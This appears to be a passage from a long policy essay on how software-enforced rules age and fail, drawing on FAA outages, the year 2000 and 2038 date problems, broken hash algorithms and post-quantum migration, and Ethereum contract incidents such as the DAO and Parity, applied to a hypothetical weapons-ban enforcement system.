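Each year's postponement can look sensible because, at a 5% discount rate, delaying a $31 billion project by one year saves 31 − 31/1.05, or about $1.5 billion. EconoTimes' *U.S. Air-Traffic Outage Exposes Risks in FAA Modernization* (2026) reports that airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights during the November disruption. To offset that saving, each cancellation would have to cost about $120,000, or $800 for each of 150 passengers. The calculation leaves out extra upkeep and the chance that an outage causes a crash. It also assumes that the project will cost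 the same next year, though the people who understand the old equipment may have retired by then.

### Stopping everything or permitting everything

None of these outages caused a collision. The service that supported the rule about keeping aircraft apart failed, but people kept the rule in force by reducing traffic. Once departures stop, the number of aircraft in the air falls as flights land, and controllers can manage the rest with methods that need little or no radar. They can assign aircraft different heights, ask pilots to report their positions, and leave longer gaps. Airliners also carry equipment that warns pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close, but these measures together could not support 45,000 flights a day.

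Such outages have been few, and the ones at Newark were short, so luck may have helped prevent accidents. Working equipment doesn't guarantee safety either. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, though there was no comparable outage.

An enforcement system with no people to fall back on needs a default for when it breaks. It fails closed if everything it controls then stops, and fails open if everything goes through. In a power cut, for example, an electric lock fails closed if it stays locked and fails open if it releases the door. A ground stop is a way of failing closed for aircraft at the gate, which can wait safely. Aircraft in the air cannot stop, so controllers have to keep guiding them.

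Suppose the software behind the weapons ban must approve every shipment of certain materials, and nobody is trained to do this by hand. If it fails closed, hospitals and factories with legitimate uses for the materials have to wait. If it fails open, a violator can ship whatever they like until somebody repairs it. Let *s* be the daily cost of stopping legitimate shipments, *T* the length of the outage in days, *q* the chance that a violator gets enough material through to build the weapon, and *H* the harm that would follow. Failing closed is the better default if

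sT < qH

For example, suppose stopping shipments costs $50 million a day, the outage lasts three days and the harm would be $1 trillion. Failing closed is then better whenever *q* is above 0.015%. A violator who knew that the system failed open could also have a shipment ready and cause an outage, which would raise *q* considerably. A short stop is therefore probably worth its cost if the weapon is dangerous enough. But if the system fails closed, a state that wanted to discredit the ban or hurt a rival's industry could cause outages too.

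The case for failing closed depends on someone being able to repair the system. The two nationwide stops lasted only hours because technicians could find the fault. If nobody could repair the enforcement system, a stop would cost over $18 billion in the first year and continue after that. The member states would almost certainly start letting shipments through without checks, so a system designed to fail closed would fail open, with no plan for deciding what to let through.

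Some parts of the system could not fail closed on their own. If a laboratory camera breaks, for example, work there continues, so the treaty would have to require work to stop whenever monitoring is lost, and someone would have to enforce that. Neither failing open nor failing closed helps if the system seems to be working but produces wrong results, as the notice system did for some hours in January 2023.

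The choice also affects how long the ban is likely to last. If the system fails open, the ban could lapse without most members noticing. A stop is hard to ignore, and may persuade them either to pay for upkeep or to give up the ban. The FAA rated all its systems after the 2023 outage, and Congress provided $12.5 billion within three months of the first Newark failure, though outages were not the only reason. After the November stop, President Trump said that Congress "seems to be very receptive now" to spending more. But four decades of delay suggest that such attention fades.

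A better design would copy the ground stop more closely. It would hold new shipments, let those already on their way finish under guard, and have inspectors approve urgent ones by hand. That would need enough inspectors. They would have to keep practising for a breakdown that might not come for decades, and their training would be easy to cut in the meantime.

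## Parts that expire: the year 2000 repair and cryptographic algorithms

Nobody could have predicted the day the FAA's old network would fail, but programmers could tell decades ahead when the year 2000 problem would cause failures. Cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical procedures that keep messages secret and show who sent them, also stop being safe to use, but on a date that is hard to predict. In both cases the hazard comes from outside the program and does not decrease as the program ages. The lines of code that Spinellis and colleagues studied became less likely to change the longer they had lasted, but a date calculation that had worked since 1970 was no safer on 1 January 2000 than one written in 1998.

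### Two-digit years

Early programmers stored years as two digits because memory was expensive and a punched card held only 80 characters. Programs calculated lengths of time by subtracting one year from another. In 1999, a program would calculate the age of someone born in 1940 as 99 − 40 = 59, but in 2000 the same calculation gave 0 − 40 = −40. Depending on how the program handled the minus sign, it might treat a 60-year-old as a 40-year-old, reject the record or stop.

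The programmer Bob Bemer was already warning about this in 1971. Few owners acted while the date was far off, and many assumed they would have replaced their programs by then. The Social Security Administration started work in 1989, after one of its programs ran into dates beyond 1999. Most large organisations began only in the second half of the 1990s.

Programmers had two main ways to repair a program. One was to expand the date field so that every stored year had four digits. This was a lasting solution, but the owner had to convert all the old data and change every program, form and screen that used it, usually at the same time. The other was windowing, which left the data alone and added a rule for inferring the century. With a pivot of 20, for example, the program read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Programmers could repair one program at a time this way, which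 made it much cheaper. But a window covers only a hundred years, so in 2010 such a program would treat someone born in 1905 as a child born in 2005.

With either method, most of the work was finding the dates and testing the result. The US Commerce Department estimated that the country spent about $100 billion on the problem, including over $8 billion in federal spending. Worldwide estimates usually start at $300 billion, but they are based partly on forecasts like Gartner's from 1995.

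The deadline removed the usual reason for delay. Under the replacement rule, an owner can often save money by waiting another year, as the FAA did for decades. But a program that could not handle dates after 1999 would lose much of its value on a single day, so its owner had nothing to gain by waiting beyond it. Some owners replaced old equipment instead of repairing it. The FAA changed mainframes in 1999 partly because IBM no longer had people who could check the old machines' internal code for date faults. Because everyone faced the same date, managers did not have to argue about when the failure would come, and banks, suppliers and regulators were all asking one another for proof of readiness at the same time.

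### Whether the work was needed

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about how much of the repair work was needed. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending was unnecessary. Countries such as Italy and South Korea had prepared far less than the United States or Australia and had no obvious extra trouble, and the same was true of many small firms and schools. On this view, owners should have repaired their vital systems in advance and fixed the rest only if they failed.

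The comparison between countries is weaker than it looks. Countries that started repairs late often used operating systems and packaged software that American suppliers had already corrected, and they could copy methods that others had paid to develop. Many also depended less on computers.

Some faults that escaped repair did harm. From January to May 2000, a hospital laboratory's program in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The program kept running and producing plausible numbers, so no breakdown alerted anyone to the errors, and "fix on failure" works only if somebody notices the failure.

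Quiggin is probably right about a good deal of office equipment. The argument is much less convincing for tax, pensions and banking, where a few weeks of wrong records could have been very hard to correct, but nobody tested this by leaving those systems unrepaired. The dispute is about whether the repair was worth the money. Either way, owners repaired a huge number of neglected programs, many of them badly documented, by a fixed date. This is a useful counterexample to the IRS and the FAA, whose deadlines could move.

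### The repairs that ran out

A windowed program has a new deadline at its pivot year. In January 2020, *New Scientist* reported an estimate that about 80% of the computers repaired in 1999 had used windowing. Many programmers had chosen 2020 as the pivot, again expecting someone to replace the program before then. The magazine linked several failures that month to these repairs, including some cash registers in Poland that could not print receipts and parking meters in New York that refused bank cards. The meters' maker blamed an expiry date in a security setting, so their connection to the repairs is uncertain.

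A clearer example is Splunk, a program that organisations use to search computer logs for faults and intrusions. Its rule for recognising dates accepted two-digit years only if they began with 9, 0 or 1, so from 1 January 2020 an unpatched copy would misread the new year. The company was founded in 2003, after the software industry had spent years removing the year 2000 problem, yet its programmers built a version of that problem into new software.

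The next common limit falls in 2038. Many systems derived from Unix, an operating system of the 1970s, store time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. If they keep that number in 32 binary digits, one of which records the sign, the largest value is

2^31 − 1 = 2,147,483,647

The count of seconds reaches its limit at 03:14:07 Greenwich time on 19 January 2038. One second later it wraps round to a large negative number, which the computer reads as a date in December 1901. Most modern computers already use 64 binary digits, which postpones the limit by about 292 billion years. The Linux kernel has supported the larger format even on 32-bit machines since 2020. Old data formats and small devices inside industrial equipment are harder to deal with, because their owners may not know they contain a clock.

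Programs that calculate future dates reach the limit early. In May 2006, some installations of AOLserver, a web server program, began to crash because administrators had set a timeout of a billion seconds to mean "never", and a billion seconds from then was past the limit in January 2038. A sensor installed under the weapons ban in 2030 could easily have the same fault, and if its readings were dated 1901, the detection software might discard them as errors.

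### How a signature stops being proof

Anyone who reads the code can see its calendar limits, but cryptography has limits that even its designers may not know.

An enforcement system must verify that an order or software update comes from someone entitled to send it, which it can do by checking a digital signature. The sender's computer reduces the update to a short fingerprint called a hash, then signs the hash with a private key that only the sender holds. The receiving machine recalculates the hash and checks the signature with a matching public key. Blockchains depend on signatures in a similar way. The method fails if somebody can produce a collision, two different files with the same hash, because a signature on one is then also valid for the other. If officials of the weapons ban signed an update that adds a new sensor, the machines would also accept a different update with the same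 hash that makes them ignore a particular factory.

SHA-1, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 1995, was for years the standard way to calculate a hash. It produces 160 binary digits, so finding a collision by trial should take about 2^80 attempts. In February 2005, the Chinese cryptographers Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method that needed about 2^69 attempts, roughly 2,000 times fewer. That was still too many to carry out in practice, but the method showed that the design was weaker than people had believed.

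NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 to make signatures after 2013. In February 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published the first SHA-1 collision, two different PDF files with the same hash. The calculation had taken the equivalent of 6,500 years on a single ordinary processor and 110 years on a graphics processor. By 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin had used about $75,000 of rented computing to produce a more dangerous type of collision, in which the attacker can choose how each file begins. NIST plans to retire SHA-1 completely by the end of 2030, almost 26 years after the first theoretical attack and almost 14 after the first collision.

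Twelve years of warning gave the most exposed users enough time to replace SHA-1. No one knew when a collision would appear, but browser makers gave websites a known, shared deadline by setting their own dates for rejecting sites that relied on SHA-1. Google's Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates in January 2017, a month before the collision appeared.

Old algorithms stayed in use longer where nobody set a deadline for replacing them. Wang and colleagues produced collisions for an earlier hash, MD5, in 2004. Eight years later, security researchers discovered Flame, a spying program whose operators had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft certificate, so that Windows computers accepted Flame as a genuine update. Although the weakness was public, Microsoft still used MD5 in one neglected part of its systems, and the attackers found it before the company did.

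### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether an owner has left a migration too late. Let *x* be the number of years for which information must stay protected, *y* the number of years the migration will take, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the present algorithm. There is trouble if

x + y > z

Mosca had in mind quantum computers, which use the physics of very small systems to solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers can. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two widely used kinds of public-key cryptography. No such machine exists yet, but some experts expect one within 10 to 20 years, according to GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026). NIST estimates that replacing the old algorithms everywhere could also take 10 to 20 years, according to EconoTimes'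 *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

Suppose the members of the weapons ban exchange reports that must stay secret for ten years, migrating to a new algorithm takes ten years, and attackers will be able to break the old one in 15. The secrecy period and the migration total 20 years, which is more than 15. A report sent in year nine, just before the migration ends, has to stay secret until year 19, but an attacker can read it from year 15. To be safe, the members would have to finish migrating by year five.

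The calculation applies only if the attacker has kept a copy of the message, which is easy to do. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order, warns that adversaries may collect American information now and decrypt it once they have the machines. Some of what inspectors learn, such as the design of a weapon or the name of an informant, might need protection for thirty years. In that case *x* alone exceeds *z*, and even an overnight migration would come too late to protect the messages already copied.

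A signature on an order only has to resist forgery until a machine checks it on arrival, because a forgery made years later cannot change what the machine did. For orders, therefore, *x* is close to zero, and the members only need to finish migrating before the algorithm is broken. But if the key is fixed in a sensor's hardware, migrating means replacing the sensor, and *y* may be as long as the sensor's working life.

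### New standards and chosen deadlines

According to NCCoE's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, NIST began work on replacements in 2016 and released its first three standards in August 2024. The two for general use are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which is for digital signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Nobody knows how to solve these problems efficiently, even with a quantum computer.

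*NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that the executive order requires federal agencies to move their most important systems to the new algorithms by the end of 2030 for key agreement and the end of 2031 for signatures. NIST warned that these dates "leave little margin". For other systems, NIST will discourage the old public-key algorithms after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the world's web traffic, had set a target of 2029.

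GAO examined 24 agencies and found that none had fully carried out three basic preparations for replacing vulnerable cryptography, which include listing where they use it and estimating what replacement would cost. Many lacked people who understood the subject. An owner who does not know which algorithms a system contains cannot estimate *y*, and agencies that struggle to describe their old COBOL programs will probably also struggle to describe the cryptography inside them.

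The year 2000 repair started similarly, since owners had to find the dates in their software before they could fix them. Unlike the year 2000, the 2030 and 2035 deadlines are dates that officials chose. Attackers need not wait until then, and a system whose owner misses the deadline will show no visible change, so owners are under less pressure to finish.

### The findings of late 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, published research on lattice cryptography that described a theoretical attack, requiring a quantum computer, on the type of problem behind the new standards. NIST (2026) assessed the results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in those standards. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) found the results somewhat reassuring, because the AI companies were evidently trying to break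 ML-KEM and ML-DSA and this was the best they had come up with.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December that each had independently found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, but did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's new standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and are not an immediate threat to the public.

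Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), supported that account, calling the discovery new and valid, according to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, in The Record. He declined to say whether it involved quantum computers, and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

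The two sets of findings are easy to confuse because they became public in the same week and AI models produced both. NIST's reassurance applies only to the new standards, not to systems that still use the old ones.

Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms are affected. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the most sensitive American networks, told their operators to speed up their migration and look for certain algorithms, including most of the smaller elliptic curves. Valsorda inferred that the common 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. This is plausible, but nobody in a position to know has confirmed it. Garrett (2026) points out in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA normally recommends one algorithm of each type, so an algorithm missing from its list is not necessarily insecure. However, Garrett too found parts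 of the advice odd.

The findings also bear on a common reason for trusting old algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI describe cryptographic systems as earning trust "by surviving repeated attempts to break them". There is some truth in this, since analysts usually find the worst designs early, and it resembles the falling hazard of old lines of code. But the newly found weaknesses had been in the mathematics from the beginning, and decades of attack had not revealed them. An algorithm has survived only a certain amount of effort by a certain kind of attacker. If a hundred researchers had studied it for thirty years, that would be 3,000 years of work. If AI systems could do as much in one year, the hazard per year could rise steeply even though the algorithm had not changed.

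### Less warning and faster repair

Users of SHA-1 had twelve years between the first theoretical attack and a collision, but users of the algorithms in which weaknesses were found in 2026 do not know how long they have. The AI companies say in their statement that they found these weaknesses in "recent months" and that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. If a hostile government had found them first, users might have had no warning. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) describes cryptography as "developing more quickly than we are used to".

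Secrecy makes the warning less useful, because an owner told to hurry but not what to replace first may spend a lot on the wrong parts. Soghoian (2026) makes this criticism in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* and wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak. Publishing the details would also help attackers, so there is a case for withholding them for a while, but it gets weaker the longer a migration takes. Soghoian also reports that the NSA has since halted the companies' cryptographic research and proposed rules for resuming it, which he thinks unwise. A halt would delay American discoveries but would not stop researchers elsewhere from making their own.

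Repairs can speed up as well. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own migrations several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, less than seven months away. This is still only a plan, both companies are rich and have recent software, and they did not specifically credit AI in their statement. Still, AI systems that can read old code should make it easier to find and replace its cryptography. Systems that update themselves were already moving quickly. Whitehouse put the share of British internet traffic with post-quantum protection at about 70%, though the NCSC has kept its 2030 date for the highest-priority systems.

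Even if AI shortened the warning and the repair equally, owners could be worse off. Suppose it divides both by *k*. Mosca's condition for trouble becomes x + y/k > z/k, which is the same as

kx + y > z

The time a secret must last, *x*, does not shrink, so dividing *y* and *z* by *k* makes it count *k* times as much in the comparison. With *x* = 3, *y* = 8 and *z* = 12, the owner is safe because *x* + *y* is 11, which is less than *z*. If *y* and *z* are halved, *x* + *y* is 7 and *z* is 6, so the owner is no longer safe. For signatures, where *x* is about zero, halving both would not change the result. In practice *y* and *z* are unlikely to shrink together, because a single discovery can break an algorithm everywhere, while each owner has to migrate separately and some must send people to replace hardware.

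For the weapons ban, the worst case would be a break in the signatures that protect updates. Machines could no longer distinguish a repair sent as an update from a forgery, so inspectors would have to visit every machine. The member states could prevent this by requiring every update to carry two signatures based on different mathematics, so that one discovery would not break both. NIST's guidance allows a similar combination of old and new encryption for sensitive systems, though this takes more computing.

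Somebody must also have the authority to change the algorithms. Anyone who can install new keys on the enforcement machines can probably use those keys to sign a new rule, so founders who wanted to make the ban unalterable would have to deny everyone that authority. The machines would then keep using the original signature algorithm after someone had broken it, and would accept a new rule from whoever broke it.

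## Blockchain contracts that enforce rules without an operator

Founders who wanted a rule that nobody could change might write it into a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and no single owner controls. Ethereum, which started in 2015, is the best-known blockchain that can run programs. These programs, called smart contracts, hold money or records and are the closest existing example of code that enforces a rule by itself. The author of a smart contract can permanently give up the power to change it, whereas the IRS or a bank can always order a change to its software.

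### How a contract runs

*Introduction to smart contracts*, a guide on Ethereum's website, defines a contract as code and data stored at an address on the blockchain. Suppose a contract holds 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, and must pay them to Alice on request after 1 January 2030. After that date, Alice sends the contract a signed request, and one of the computers that maintain the network includes it in a block, a batch of transactions. Ethereum now adds a block about every 12 seconds. *EVMPatch* (2020) explains that every full node, a computer that checks the whole record, must then run the contract itself. If a node gets a different result from the one in the block, it rejects the block. Alice also pays a fee, measured in units called gas, for each instruction the contract carries out, so that nobody can tie up the network with a program that never ends.

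The owner of a node can still edit the copy on that machine. If Bob changes his copy to pay himself the 100 ether, the other nodes will reject his new balance and keep using the original contract. The code therefore stays fixed only because the other node owners refuse to use an altered version. Keeping thousands of copies protects the contract against broken machines but not against a mistake in its own code, which every node will repeat.

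The members of the weapons ban could use such a contract to hold deposits. Each member might deposit $1 billion, which the contract would divide among the others if inspectors reported that the member had broken the ban. No court would have to order the payment, because the contract would already hold the money. But the contract could not be used to inspect a laboratory or physically stop a truck.

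### The DAO and the two ledgers

The DAO was an investment fund without managers. Its members were to vote on which projects to finance, and a contract would pay out the money. According to bad.technology's *The DAO Hack*, the fund raised 12.7 million ether, about $150 million, from 11,000 investors. On 17 June 2016 an attacker drained 3.6 million ether from it. *USCSA* (2025), a paper on contract security, values the stolen ether at over $60 million.

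The attacker exploited the order of two steps in a withdrawal: the contract sent the ether first and reduced the member's balance afterwards. On Ethereum, sending ether to a contract can run that contract's code, so the attacker's contract responded to each payment by requesting another withdrawal before the balance had changed. In a simplified example, someone with a balance of 10 ether who made 20 such requests would receive 200. Reducing the balance first would have prevented this. Every node ran the code correctly, and the withdrawals were valid under the contract's own rules.

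The same rules kept the stolen ether from being moved for several weeks, which gave people time to argue. Developers first proposed a soft fork, a tightening of the network's rules that would make miners, who then produced the blocks, refuse to move the money. Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, put the choice to the community. The developers dropped the idea after researchers found that attackers could use the new check to clog the network. Meanwhile, a group of friendly hackers tried to steal the money back and partly succeeded (Fortune, 2016).

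The alternative was a hard fork, a change of rules that older software does not accept. Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that neither the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, nor "any other single entity" could make the decision. Developers released software that let the people running nodes choose. The fork took place on 20 July, and Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that about 85% of miners followed it. The fork moved about 12 million ether from the contracts of the attacker and the friendly hackers into a new contract from which investors could reclaim their money. It reassigned the balances but left the earlier transactions in the record, although Fortune described it as a full rollback of the attacker's transactions.

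A minority kept the original ledger, which became Ethereum Classic. In their declaration of independence, published by Ethereum Classic, its supporters defend a blockchain free from "censorship, fraud or third party interference". In *Onward from the Hard Fork* (Buterin, 2016), the Foundation committed its resources to the forked chain but accepted that others could run their own. Both groups had started with the same contract and history, but they chose to run different software, so the investors got their money back on the forked ledger and the attacker kept it on the original.

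### The Parity wallets

Parity Technologies made wallets that required several owners to approve a payment. To save on fees, the company gave each wallet only a short program, which relied on one shared contract, the library, for most of its functions, including withdrawals. The library's address was fixed in the wallets' code.

Parity had never initialised the library, so the first person to call its setup function would become its owner. A user had pointed this out in August 2017, according to the law firm Proskauer. Parity took this as a suggested enhancement and planned to include it in a later update, according to the security firm Sophos. On 6 November someone using the name devops199 called the function, became the owner and deleted the library. This froze 513,774 ether, then worth about $150 million, in 587 wallets.

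The owners still had their keys and the ledger still showed their balances, but the code they needed to spend the ether was gone. The cryptocurrency researcher Patrick McCorry told Fortune (2017) that only a hard fork could recover the ether. In April 2018 a Parity developer formally proposed one that would restore the library. Opponents feared this would set a precedent for reversing every expensive mistake. In a vote weighted by holdings of ether, about 55% of the vote was against the proposal and 39% in favour. The network never adopted it, and the ether has stayed frozen.

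A repair was technically possible in both cases, so the outcomes depended on how many people wanted one. The DAO held about 14% of all ether, while the Parity wallets held about half a percent. The DAO's investors also faced a thief and a deadline, and by 2018 people had seen a fork split the community. Two cases are too few to show which of these factors mattered most, but none of them concerns how hard the code was to change.

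### Tornado Cash under sanctions

Tornado Cash makes payments hard to trace. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 10 ether, in a shared pool and keeps a secret number. Later the user withdraws the money to a new address by submitting a mathematical proof that they know the secret number for one of the unclaimed deposits. The proof does not reveal which deposit it is. If the pool contains 1,000 deposits, an observer with no other clues has a one in a thousand chance of matching the withdrawal to the right deposit. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up their power to alter the pools.

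The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's *US Treasury removed sanctions against Tornado Cash*. Reuters' *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash* reports that the government accused it of helping to launder more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. The project's website went down, and Circle, which issues a digital dollar, froze its tokens at the sanctioned addresses. But the pools kept working for anyone who could reach them without the website.

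For part of late 2022, most new blocks came through services that left out Tornado Cash transactions. That level of exclusion could only delay the transactions. If 80% of blocks exclude a transaction, it has a 20% chance of getting into each block, so it waits five blocks on average, or about a minute. Stopping it would require every block producer to leave it out, or a majority to reject any block that included it. The sanctions damaged the service more than the code, because fewer people used the pools and each depositor had fewer others to hide among.

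Six users sued, and Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) says the dispute was over whether the government could sanction open-source contracts as it sanctions entities. On 26 November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that it could not in this case. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the court found that the unchangeable contracts were not "property" under the sanctions law, and were not "contracts" or "services" under the Treasury's own definitions. The court reasoned that nobody can own something that nobody can control or keep others from using. A district court in Texas ordered the sanctions reversed in January 2025, according to The Block's *Treasury Department lifts sanctions on Tornado Cash* (2025), and the Treasury lifted them on 21 March. The Treasury cited "novel legal and policy issues" and described the decision as a matter of its own discretion in a statement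 quoted in WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025).

The pools have outlasted the sanctions, but governments could still prosecute the developers. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on two other charges.

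People who held Tornado Cash's token could still vote to change some parts of it. In May 2023 an attacker hid code in a proposal and gained enough votes to control the voting. The deposits in the main pools were safe because the developers had made sure that no vote could affect them.

### The upkeep that remains

A fixed contract needs no repairs, but it depends on people to keep the underlying network running. On Ethereum, validators replaced miners in 2022. They deposit ether as security and earn new ether and fees for producing and checking blocks. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts their deposits at 37 million ether. If ether lost most of its value, fewer people would find the work worthwhile, and an attacker could buy a controlling share more cheaply.

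Ethereum Classic still relies on miners, and it has far fewer of them than Ethereum had. In August 2020, attackers used rented computing power to replace thousands of its blocks and spend the same coins twice, taking more than $5 million. Ethereum Classic's supporters had refused on principle to rewrite the ledger, but they did not have enough computing power to stop the attackers from rewriting it.

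Storage costs money too. Reactive Network's *Glamsterdam Gives Ethereum a Second Gas Meter* points out that every node must keep a contract's data forever, including nodes that join ten years from now. The user pays only once. Glamsterdam is an Ethereum upgrade that the infrastructure company Dwellir expected in the last quarter of 2026. It would charge 1,530 gas per byte, or 183,600 gas for a new 120-byte account. None of that fee goes to the people who will be storing the account in fifty years, so they will do it only if the network is still worth running for other reasons.

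Programmers also have to maintain the software that nodes run. At the time of the DAO fork, this software existed in several languages, including a Rust version from Parity. Its maintainers stopped supporting that version in 2022, and the contracts kept running because node owners could switch to another version.

Upgrades to this software can change what an old contract does. For example, reading a stored value originally cost 50 gas, and *Dissecting the EIP-2930 Optional Access Lists* (2023) lists the later prices: 200 in 2016, 800 in 2019 and, under a 2020 proposal, 2,100 for the first reading of a value in a transaction. Developers raised the price because reading had become more work as the record grew, and attackers could stall the network with operations that cost too little. But after the DAO theft, programmers had been urged to send ether by methods that allow the receiving contract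 only 2,300 gas, so that it cannot call back for more ether. That allowance would cover at most 46 readings at 50 gas each, 11 at 200, two at 800 and one at 2,100.

The increase of December 2019 broke contracts made by Aragon, which provides software for running organisations on Ethereum. Its older contracts now needed 2,359 gas to receive ether in this way, 59 more than the limit. They had followed the best practice of their time, and nobody could upgrade them, so Aragon advised the users most at risk to create new organisations and move their money. CoinDesk put the number of affected Aragon contracts at 680 in *Ethereum's Istanbul Upgrade Will Break 680 Smart Contracts on Aragon*. Across the whole network, the security firm Dedaub identified over 800 contracts that were highly likely to fail, according to its *Rising Gas Prices Are Threatening Our Security*. *An overview of the upcoming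 Istanbul hard fork* describes wide criticism of Ethereum's developers for neglecting old contracts, and attributes the neglect to a lack of time more than a lack of solutions. The Glamsterdam upgrade would change prices again. Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) tested the new prices on past transactions and found that they would affect a small set of contracts.

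The instruction that destroyed Parity's library has also changed. Since March 2024, it deletes a contract only if the contract was created in the same transaction. The new rule would have prevented the accident, and it applies even to contracts that people wrote before the change. But if Ethereum adopted new signature algorithms across the network, contracts with an old algorithm in their own code would continue to use it.

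Many contracts also depend on information from outside. A lending contract needs the current price of a borrower's collateral, and gets it from an oracle, a service that publishes outside data on the blockchain. In May 2022 the currency luna collapsed, and a widely used price feed stopped updating at about 11 cents while the market price kept falling. Venus, a lending service on a similar blockchain, lost about $11 million because its contracts, working as written, went on accepting luna at the old price. The deposits behind the weapons ban would depend just as heavily on the inspectors' reports. Anyone who could bribe the inspectors, or steal the keys they used to sign reports, could make the contract leave a breach unpunished or confiscate an innocent member's billion.

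### Contracts with an administrator

Programmers can keep a contract's rules changeable by splitting it in two. Users deal with a proxy contract, which holds the money, the records and the address of a second contract containing the rules. To change the rules, an administrator publishes a new rules contract and points the proxy to it. The guide *Upgrading smart contracts* explains that the code at each address stays the same, but users of the proxy now run different code. Whoever holds the administrator's key can therefore change the rules and sometimes take the money.

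Most contracts are not upgradeable. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues, 2025) examined the 50.8 million contracts on Ethereum up to September 2022. It found that 14.2% were proxies and that 32.2% of proxies allowed upgrades, which implies that about 4.6% of all contracts were upgradeable. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (Qasse and colleagues, 2024) used different tests on 44 million contracts and found that 3% were upgradeable.

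Administrators also seldom use their power to upgrade contracts. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) found 830,387 upgradeable contracts on Ethereum and another large blockchain, about 10% of which had ever been upgraded. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) reports a rate of only 1.81% among 32,186 proxies. The rate depends heavily on which contracts are counted, because many are copies. In the data of Wang and colleagues, about 65,000 upgraded contracts on Ethereum had only 7,123 distinct upgrade sequences among them. More than half of the Ethereum contracts that followed the most common technical standard for upgrades had been upgraded.

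Administrators control a great deal of the money in supposedly operator-free contracts. Counting contracts also understates their importance, since a few contracts hold most of the money. At least 70 of the 500 contracts that held the most ether in early 2026 had administrator keys, according to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, and these 70 held about 2.5 million ether. Such keys also controlled about $200 billion of stablecoins (tokens tied to ordinary currencies) and other assets represented on the blockchain.

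### The case for a fixed rule and the case against

Consensys Diligence's *Upgradeability Is a Bug* (2019) defends fixed contracts with the example of an investment offer from a stranger. If the stranger only promises to pay, the investor has to trust them, but if a fixed contract will make the payment, the investor can read the code instead. An upgrade key makes trust necessary again, because the stranger can replace the code after the investor has paid. Rival states would have good reason to want the same protection, because a member that could rewrite the weapons ban during a crisis might do so just when the ban mattered most.

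Wang and colleagues collected 37 security incidents involving upgrades, with more than $400 million at stake. In 14 of them, somebody used an upgrade to insert malicious code, which cost $115 million. But the DAO and Parity lost comparable sums because nobody could correct a known kind of mistake in time. *Upgrading smart contracts* suggests requiring several people to approve an upgrade, and delaying it so that users who object can leave first. The delay also holds up urgent repairs, and a state that has built its defence policy around the ban cannot leave as easily as an investor.

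Whether a contract should have an administrator's key may depend on the contract's age. Wang and colleagues observe that attackers tend to find the flaws in contracts that can't be changed soon after launch, much as programmers replace most lines of code early. Suppose the chance that somebody exploits a flaw an administrator could have repaired is 8% in the first year and halves every year, while the chance that somebody abuses the key stays at 1% a year. If both would do the same harm, the two risks are equal in the fourth year, and the key is the greater danger after that. The founders could then keep a key for the first few years and destroy it, as the developers of Tornado Cash did.

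This works only if the surroundings stay the same. Aragon's contracts had no fault in 2018, but a change to the network broke them in 2019. A new way of making the weapon could likewise make the ban fail after fifty years without trouble, long after the key needed to repair it was gone.

### Code, or the people running it

These contracts lasted because people kept running the network. The code mattered mainly because it determined what would happen if nobody acted. A company's directors could have ordered the Parity library restored in an afternoon. On Ethereum, supporters of restoring it had to persuade most of a large and divided community to install new software, while opponents only had to do nothing. This inertia was strong, but it weakened quickly in 2016 when enough people had money at stake.

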